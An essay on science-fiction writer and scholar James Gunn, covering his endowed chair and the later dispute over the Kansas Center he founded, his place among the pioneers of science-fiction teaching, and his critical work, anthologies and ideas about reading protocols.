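Gunn also thought the Center needed a professor with a named chair. He asked several of the field's most famous and successful writers to help pay for one, but they always had other commitments, so he paid for it himself. In 2014 he gave $600,000, with the rest to follow from his estate. The fundraising page describes a $2 million gift but puts the bequest at $1.5 million, which would make the total $2.1 million. Other accounts give $1.5 million for the whole endowment.

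The sources also disagree about where the chair belongs, though the difference probably seemed minor in 2014. Amazing Stories' *Prof. Emeritus James Gunn Puts Money Where His Pulps Is*, relying on the university's endowment association, placed it "within the Department of English." The Center for the Study of Science Fiction's *James Gunn bio* ties it to the Center "rather than any specific department."

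### Was he the founder?

McKitterick says Gunn and Williamson were the first to offer university science-fiction courses for credit. But Gunn did not include himself among the four pioneers of science-fiction teaching he named in his 1996 article: Williamson, Thomas Clareson, Mark Hillegas and Sam Moskowitz.

The dates support him. Moskowitz, a fan and historian of the genre, ran an evening course at the City College of New York in 1953. Hillegas taught a course for credit at Colgate University in 1962, seven years before the student-organized class at Kansas. Williamson was teaching science fiction at Eastern New Mexico University in the 1960s, and in the early 1970s he surveyed the new courses around the country. In 1959 Clareson, at the College of Wooster in Ohio, founded *Extrapolation*, the field's first academic journal. He was also the first president of SFRA, founded in 1970, ten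 years before Gunn became its president.

Research on science fiction goes back even further than the teaching of it. In 1934, J. O. Bailey finished a doctoral dissertation on early science fiction. He couldn't interest the academic presses in it, and a New York bookseller published it in 1947 as *Pilgrims through Space and Time*, the first full-length academic study of the genre, as Wolfe (2021) recounts in *Fandom, Academia, and the Literati*. Gunn's master's thesis came 17 years after Bailey's dissertation. Wolfe calls the thesis "seminal," but it didn't come out as a book until 2018, so for decades few scholars can have read it whole.

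If criticism by people outside universities counts, others preceded even Bailey. Westfahl (1999), in *The Popular Tradition of Science Fiction Criticism, 1926-1980*, traces a continuous discussion of what science fiction is and what it's for to Hugo Gernsback, who launched *Amazing Stories* in 1926. Readers answered his editorials in letters and then in their own amateur magazines. In 1937, the year Gunn turned 14, a small California press collected Clyde Beck's essays from one of these magazines as *Hammer and Tongs*, which Westfahl considers the first book devoted entirely to science-fiction criticism.

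Gunn did not found science-fiction studies, and probably no one person did. He belongs to the generation that turned scattered courses into a permanent field of study. Kansas was unusual in the combination it offered. A student could take a course with a working science-fiction writer, meet several more, use a research collection and write stories for a degree, while schoolteachers came in the summer to learn how to teach the subject. Gunn kept most of this going for decades, much of it after he had retired.

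McKitterick's other claim, that the Center was the first of its kind in the world, is better supported but still too broad. Britain's Science Fiction Foundation dates from 1970, was housed at North East London Polytechnic and started its own journal in 1972. A polytechnic wasn't a university, so the Center may well have been the first at a major university, and McKitterick sometimes makes this narrower claim.

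### Who owns a center?

Gunn died in December 2020, and the Center soon split. According to McKitterick, the chair of English, Kathryn Conrad, told him and the associate director, Kij Johnson, on March 5, 2021, that the department would take control of the Center. He says she planned to reduce his role, pass over Johnson and shift the Center toward courses for credit, although most of its work had been outreach to writers, teachers and readers. He calls this a secret takeover that broke promises from university officials. McKitterick stepped down as director in January 2022, and Giselle Anatol, a professor of English, succeeded him.

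The English department doesn't seem to have answered these charges in public. The nearest thing to a reply is its 2023 *Letter from the Chair*, in which Conrad's successor, Marta Caminero-Santangelo, wrote that the Center "has flourished under the new leadership" of Anatol, who had worked to broaden its offerings. She did not discuss how the leadership had changed.

The older documents offer some support for McKitterick's case. The Center began under Humanistic Studies, not English, and Richard Gunn's trust agreement left spending to the Center's director, with the approval of its trustees. According to McKitterick, the Center's by-laws also allowed only its board to approve a change of director. But a center's by-laws don't necessarily bind the university that houses it, and Gunn, Johnson and McKitterick all worked in the English department. "Takeover" is a fair word for the change in control.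 Without seeing the university's promises, it's impossible to judge whether it broke them.

McKitterick also sounded much friendlier at the time. He told Locus that he would do everything he could to help Anatol with the transition, and that it was exciting to work at a school with two science-fiction programs. The second was his own Ad Astra Center, which a different part of the university, the Achievement & Assessment Institute, had launched in November 2021, according to File 770's *AAI Announces the Ad Astra Center for Science Fiction*. In the archived copy of his resignation announcement, he complains of a "diminished role." But he also calls Ad Astra an "Institute" there, a name that doesn't appear in the news reports from those months, so he seems to have revised the text afterward.

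Johnson had joined Ad Astra as associate director by March 2022, according to Locus's *Johnson Joins Ad Astra Center* (2022). A year later Ad Astra left the university too. McKitterick blames "administrative adversaries" for a new rule that forced it out, but in the Ad Astra Institute's *About Chris McKitterick* he writes only that new rules "prompted us to expand" into an independent nonprofit.

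The university kept the Center's name, its endowment and the Sturgeon Award, and the Center's website now places it under the Department of English. Since 2022 the Center has presented the award at an annual Sturgeon Symposium, which mixes scholarly panels with readings. The KU English Department's *The Gunn Center for the Study of SF* lists Conrad as interim director in 2023–24. Phillip Drake was director by the summer of 2025, and he wrote in the KU English Department's *english accents* (2025) that the Center had moved into a new room with space for more books. The Center funds graduate research, but it also runs an online book club with members around the world, so it hasn't withdrawn from the public as completely as McKitterick feared. In November 2025 it hosted a lecture by the scholar Sherryl Vint and a showing of David Lynch's *Dune*, according to the Gunn Center's *2025-2026 (Academic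 Year) Events*. It scheduled its fifth symposium, on science fiction as a literature of resistance, for October 15–16, 2026, according to the Gunn Center's *2026 Sturgeon Symposium*.

Ad Astra took over the summer teaching. For 2026 it advertised two-week residential workshops, one in short fiction led by McKitterick and one in novels led by Johnson and Barbara Webb, along with online classes and retreats for former students. It also listed Gunn's old institute on science-fiction literature for "hopefully Summer 2026."

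## What did his histories, anthologies and criticism say about science fiction?

Gunn wrote criticism for almost as long as he wrote fiction. He argued that science fiction is about how people respond to change, which is fairly easy to defend. He also argued that readers have to approach it differently from other fiction, which other people disputed.

### From the thesis to a definition

Gunn's 1951 master's thesis, published in full as *Modern Science Fiction* (Gunn 2018), mostly classifies the plots of 1940s science fiction into plots of circumstance and plots of creation. The plots of circumstance include a being in an alien environment, a future being in a future world, and mutations. The plots of creation cover new forms of life and experiments in other fields. Judging by the chapter titles, characters land in a strange situation in the first kind of plot and cause one by making something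 in the second. A much shorter opening part discusses the philosophy of the genre.

The pulp magazine *Dynamic Science Fiction* ran a two-part article from each half of Gunn's thesis between March 1953 and January 1954, and then folded. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the magazine rates its nonfiction, including these articles, as more lasting than its fiction.

In his thesis, Gunn already sorted stories by how the characters relate to their surroundings, and his later definition of science fiction starts from a similar idea. He published it in 1977 in the first volume of his anthology series *The Road to Science Fiction*, and a university handout, *Proposed Definitions of Science Fiction*, reproduces it. Science fiction, he wrote, deals with "the effects of change on people in the real world," projected into the past, the future or distant places. It often concerns scientific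 or technological change. It usually involves something more important than one person or community, and often civilization or the whole human race is in danger.

In Gunn's definition of science fiction, the words "real world" exclude fantasy, because he thought the genre assumes a knowable universe without the supernatural. The word "change" excludes most realistic fiction. The words "often" and "usually" make a new machine or a threatened planet optional, so the definition also covers sociological stories like Gunn's own.

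Space adventure is hard to classify. Edgar Rice Burroughs's Mars stories are set in a distant place, but their heroes mostly act as Tarzan does in the jungle. Gunn thought such books were best called science-fantasy or adventure science fiction, and he recommended watching *Star Wars* as a fairy tale. His approach is consistent, but it excludes much of what most people mean by science fiction.

In 1972, the critic Darko Suvin had defined science fiction very differently, as "the literature of cognitive estrangement." Estrangement means that the story is set in a world unlike the author's own, which makes the familiar world look strange. Cognition means that the reader can make rational sense of the difference. Suvin's test for science fiction was whether a story had both and they interacted. In *SF and the Genological Jungle*, Suvin (1973) insisted that nobody can study a field until it has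 at least rough boundaries.

Gunn's definition describes what a story is about, while Suvin's describes how the story's world relates to the author's. A story about a perfectly stable utopia fits Suvin's definition, but it fits Gunn's only if a visitor arrives and is affected by the utopia. Popular fiction is also less likely to fit Suvin's definition. The New York Review of Books complained that a sentence like "Xodar listened in incredulous astonishment" estranges nobody and requires no thought, although fans enjoy that kind of thing.

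Gunn and Suvin also wanted different things for the genre. Matthew Candelaria, who edited the anthology *Speculations on Speculation* with Gunn in 2005, placed Suvin among the critics who bring science fiction close to realistic fiction so that scholars will take it equally seriously. Gunn also wanted scholars to take science fiction seriously, but he wanted to keep it separate from realistic fiction. He still reprinted two of Suvin's essays in the anthology.

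In his introduction to that book, Gunn compared defining science fiction to measuring an electron, and he shortened his own definition to "the literature of change." The shorter definition is easier to remember but much weaker, since *War and Peace* is also about people living through change. He added that science fiction has to keep changing or it will stop being science fiction. It is very hard to think of a counterexample to this claim, because it excludes any science fiction that stops changing.

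In *The Worldview of Science Fiction*, Gunn traced the genre to Darwin. He thought it rested on two premises: people adapt when their conditions change, and, unlike other animals, they can recognize what has shaped them and sometimes choose to act differently. Naturalist novelists of the late nineteenth century also treated people as products of their environment, but their characters gained at best a sense of tragic loss from recognizing this.

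Gunn's main example was Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, in which people have lived in roofed cities for so long that they can't bear the idea of going outdoors. The detective solves a murder partly because he can consider an idea that others find unthinkable, and in the sequel he fights his own fear of open spaces and organizes others to do the same.

These premises exclude a lot of science fiction. J. G. Ballard's stories don't fit them, because change paralyzes his characters. When Gunn searched for stories from around the world for the last *Road* volume, he found that many writers recognized humanity's evolutionary past but had less faith that people could rise above it. He admitted that his premises might hold only for American science fiction. Even that is probably too broad, since Ballard had American admirers and imitators, but the premises accurately describe the stories Campbell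 liked to publish.

### *Alternate Worlds*

In the spring after Gunn's first regular course, a Prentice-Hall editor visited his office and asked him for a textbook on writing fiction. Gunn declined but offered his twelve lectures on the history of science fiction. *Alternate Worlds: The Illustrated History of Science Fiction* came out in 1975 with an introduction by Asimov. A much later SFCrowsnest review called the book unique for its many photographs of writers.

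The history runs from Plato through Poe, Hawthorne, Verne and Wells to the pulp magazines and their editors, and as far as Ballard. Gunn broke it up with lists of inventions and discoveries, such as the steam turbine in 1884 and Baltimore's electric street railway in 1885. Kirkus Reviews found these lists deadly in September 1975, but they fit his argument, because if science fiction is about the effects of change, its history should include what was changing.

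The book, which Gunn called a "consensus history," is optimistic. He objected to the "dismal view of man" in writers like Aldous Huxley and Nevil Shute. In his account, the message of science fiction is that man "will not surrender peacefully" and will learn to live under water or on a frozen Earth if he has to.

Critics agreed that the book's main fault was its thin coverage of recent writers. Kirkus thought Gunn had tried to include too many and said very little about any of them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the book competent but complains that many writers from later years are only names in paragraph-long lists. Any one-volume history has to treat some writers briefly, but Gunn's choices about which ones are harder to excuse. The New York Review noted that he mentioned Ursula K. Le Guin only once, six years after *The Left Hand of Darkness*. A revised edition in 2018 gave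 women only slightly more space.

The New York Review also called the book an "amiable ramble" through American science fiction, with brief mentions of England and a chapter on Verne. But it praised Gunn's treatment of magazines and fans, and even Kirkus thought his outlines of the pulps and of Gernsback's and Campbell's careers were decent. That isn't surprising, since Gunn had read the pulps as a boy and sold stories to them as an adult.

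In 1976, the Science Fiction Research Association gave Gunn its Pilgrim Award for his contribution to scholarship, and Worldcon, the annual fan convention, gave him a special award for *Alternate Worlds*.

### *The Road to Science Fiction*

*Alternate Worlds* also led to Gunn's anthologies. In 1975 Barry Lippman, an editor at the paperback publisher Mentor, called to say he had enjoyed the book and ask for another. Gunn first suggested a collection of critical essays, which didn't interest Lippman, and then a historical anthology.

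*From Gilgamesh to Wells* (1977) collects forerunners of science fiction, including extracts from Lucian's *A True Story*, Thomas More's *Utopia* and Johannes Kepler's *Somnium*. The book turned out so much better than Gunn had expected that he proposed two more volumes, *From Wells to Heinlein* and *From Heinlein to Here*, both published in 1979. Together they continued the history from the early twentieth century to the time of publication.

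Before he had finished *From Heinlein to Here*, Gunn realized he had more stories than space and asked to split it in two. His editor at Mentor wanted to see how the books sold first. They sold well, so Gunn was given an extra volume, *From Here to Forever* (1982), which he devoted to the literary uses of science fiction.

The last two volumes took much longer. A Mentor editor had suggested an anthology of foreign science fiction, and Gunn had proposed a British one, but neither went ahead until Wolfgang Jeschke, who was reprinting the series in German, asked whether there would be more. His firm, Heyne, gave Gunn contracts for both. White Wolf published *The British Way* and *Around the World* in English in 1998. It also had an option on a seventh volume, to cover the most recent decades, but the series stopped at six.

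The original four volumes are in chronological order. Each has an introduction on the genre's development, and each story has a headnote about its author, the state of science fiction when it appeared, and what the story contributed or illustrates. Gunn told his students to read straight through, but in class he regrouped the stories by theme. A class on mad scientists, for example, covered Wells's "The New Accelerator," Julian Huxley's "The Tissue-Culture King" and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands."

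Gunn preferred to teach from stories rather than novels, partly because they let him start earlier in history. The earliest book anyone could call a science-fiction novel dates from 1818, and he thought that, apart from Wells, a teacher of novels has to rely mostly on work written since 1950. With short pieces and extracts, he could start with the fantastic voyages of antiquity and cover many more ideas in a semester.

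The first four volumes went out of print one after another around 1990. When Gunn asked a new editor about going ahead with the British and foreign volumes, the editor found that the existing books were each selling about 2,000 copies a year. Mentor's parent company, New American Library, required sales of 5,000 a year to keep a mass-market paperback in print but only 1,000 for a trade paperback, the larger and more expensive format. The series could therefore have continued in trade paperback, but the editorial board decided against it. Gunn taught from photocopies until White Wolf began reissuing the books in 1996.

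Kessel called the series "the best historical anthology of SF ever put together." He was Gunn's friend and former student, and he counted only five volumes, but it is hard to think of another anthology with so broad a scope.

### How to read "Sail On! Sail On!"

Gunn took the idea of reading protocols from the novelist and critic Samuel R. Delany, who told a meeting of literature scholars in the 1970s that many people can't read science fiction because much of the text makes no sense to them. One of his examples was a phrase about "monopole magnet mining operations" in the asteroid belt of a distant star. Delany told an interviewer that he had gone through stories phrase by phrase with willing readers who couldn't piece together a story's world from small hints in the text, and that they got better with practice.

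In *The Protocols of Science Fiction*, Gunn extended this to all kinds of writing. Asking how Alice could fall down a rabbit hole without hurting herself will ruin *Alice in Wonderland*. But readers of hard science fiction, which sticks closely to science, will miss the point if they don't ask such questions, because the invented world has to work.

In class, Gunn showed how this is done with the first sentence of Philip José Farmer's "Sail On! Sail On!": "Friar Sparks sat wedged between the wall and the realizer." Students could guess why a friar is called Sparks, but nobody could know what a realizer is. An inexperienced reader might decide that the author is confused or asking too much, and give up, while an experienced one remembers the word and trusts Farmer to explain it later.

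The friar taps a key with his forefinger. He crouches in a "toldilla," which Farmer explains is a little shanty on the poop deck, so this must be a Spanish ship. The lights of the *Niña* and the *Pinta* are beyond the railing, so the ship must be Columbus's. Then there is a carbon filament bulb above the friar's shaved head.

By now the reader can work out that this is an alternate history in which Columbus has a telegraph operator and electric light. Within another page or two, the reader also has to understand that this came about because the church embraced the ideas of the medieval friar Roger Bacon, and that Friar Sparks belongs to an order named after him.

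These details matter because Farmer uses them to mislead the reader. Someone who has carefully pieced together this world expects the ships to reach America, but they sail off the edge because the earth in the story is flat. The story suits the exercise very well, though it is an odd choice for a critic who defined science fiction by "the real world."

### The case against protocols

Gunn thought the existence of protocols was self-evident until people in an Internet newsgroup questioned it in 1996. He agreed that readers often pick up the habits by themselves, but he thought that all teaching of literature is teaching people to read, and that learning from someone experienced is quicker. He also recalled an older student, a science fiction reader for about twenty years, who told him after the course that he now read it differently and, when Gunn asked, confirmed that he meant better.

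The argument became a book, *The reading protocols of science fiction* (Gunn 2021), published six months after his death. In it he recalled SFF.net, a discussion website popular with authors too impatient to wait for SFWA's *Bulletin*.

Gunn doesn't name the newsgroup skeptics in his essay, but Damon Knight had stated the opposing principle long before. According to Westfahl, Knight declared in 1952 that "ordinary critical standards can be meaningfully applied" to science fiction, and listed originality, style, construction, logic and "garden-variety grammar" among them. His fellow critic James Blish said more bluntly that he had no interest in fiction that "cuts itself off from human life and human values."

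Gunn replied to this kind of criticism that science fiction will usually look bad to people who read it as mainstream fiction. He quoted the critic Robert Scholes, who had warned that science fiction judged by the usual criteria would always seem to lack psychological depth, verbal nuance and plausibility.

I think Gunn and Knight were partly talking about different things.

A reader has to work out Friar Sparks's world before judging the story, and the class exercise shows convincingly that this takes practice. But thin characters may still be a weakness once the reader has understood everything. Gunn also admitted that difficult books like James Joyce's *Ulysses* may demand the same close attention, so the skill isn't unique to science fiction.

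One of Gunn's examples of misreading is also unfair. He remembered a critic in *The New York Review of Books* objecting to the "funny names" in *The Left Hand of Darkness*. The critic, whose article also reviewed *Alternate Worlds*, did find the names arch, but admired Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, which is full of invented names. The critic also argued, much as Gunn did, that science fiction's thin characters are flaws only if we want from it what other fiction provides.

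### Kessel and the mainstream

Gunn had a similar argument with Kessel, who came to Kansas influenced by the New Wave, the 1960s movement toward more experimental and literary science fiction, and wanted to bring the genre closer to the mainstream. In his worldview essay, Gunn explained why he resisted. He thought mainstream novelists fill their books with character because they believe relationships matter most in life. Science-fiction writers, he argued, care more about where humanity came from and where it is going, so they spend less time on feelings. They also need plots, because in a changing world it matters what happens next.

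Gunn explains well why science fiction often has thin characters, but he argues poorly that it must have them. He caricatures mainstream fiction as a world where nothing new ever happens and people only react to repetition. A writer interested in the fate of the species can also still create a memorable character.

They never agreed about Tom Godwin's "The Cold Equations," in which a pilot finds a girl stowed away on his ship. The ship has only enough fuel to land safely without her, so he has to put her out of the airlock. It makes sense that Gunn admired the story, since the laws of physics matter more in it than anyone's feelings. But nobody in it rises above the circumstances, so by the standards of his worldview essay it is closer to naturalism than to science fiction.

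Kessel heard Gunn's side of the argument again in 1985, almost word for word, from Bruce Sterling, a much younger novelist, so it wasn't simply an older writer's nostalgia. Gunn wanted science fiction to be well written, as his volume on its literary uses shows, and still be recognizably science fiction.

### The book on Asimov

Asimov suited Gunn well as a subject because Asimov's fiction is full of ideas and plots, and critics often complain about his characters. A course on the science-fiction novel that Gunn taught with Steve Goldman illustrates his approach. They taught the *Foundation* trilogy as separate stories joined end to end, "like tinker-toys," rather than as one long novel. They also asked whether the standards of the novel were appropriate at all for A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, another book that began in a magazine. Gunn knew what a magazine writer could and couldn't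 do from assembling his own fix-ups, novels made from previously published stories.

Oxford University Press published *Isaac Asimov: The Foundations of Science Fiction* in 1982, and it won the Hugo Award for nonfiction in 1983. The Encyclopedia calls it "loyal but convincingly couched." The mention of loyalty is fair, since Asimov had written the introduction to Gunn's *Alternate Worlds*. The Hugo shows that fans valued the book, but they were also very fond of Asimov and gave his *Foundation's Edge* the award for best novel that same year. Gunn revised the study in 1996 and 2005.

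### "Let's save the world through science fiction"

By 2007 Gunn had been signing his letters and e-mails with this slogan for some years, and he made it the subject of his Grand Master speech. He told the audience it was "hyperbole, of course," and that he wasn't sure the world was in danger or that anyone could save it if it was. But he thought they should try, by introducing more people to science fiction, especially the young.

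Gunn argued that science fiction teaches things that other fiction doesn't. He said its readers learn to see existence as continuous from the remote past to the distant future, to connect today's decisions with the lives of their descendants, and to put the species above the tribe or nation. He borrowed H. G. Wells's idea that the world is in a race between education and catastrophe, and said science fiction was a major part of that education. He also repeated his two premises from Darwin, this time as a reason for hope, since people can choose "to do the right thing" if they can recognize their conditioning.

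His evidence was almost entirely personal. He described what he had found in the genre as a young reader, and he told his listeners that it had transformed "each of us, all of us." Many of them probably agreed, but science-fiction writers at a banquet were a very unrepresentative audience. He gave no evidence that readers of science fiction make better decisions than other people, or that the books changed them rather than attracting people who already thought that way.

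Some of Gunn's own observations count against his belief in the power of science fiction. He observed that the world had become more dangerous while science fiction was becoming more acceptable, and that younger people were reading less of it even as the audience for science-fiction films and television grew. Neither trend proves that the books have no effect, but a believer in their power would have hoped for the opposite. Gunn responded by adapting a line from Heinlein's *Have Space Suit—Will Travel*, saying that he didn't think they could do it, but they should die trying.
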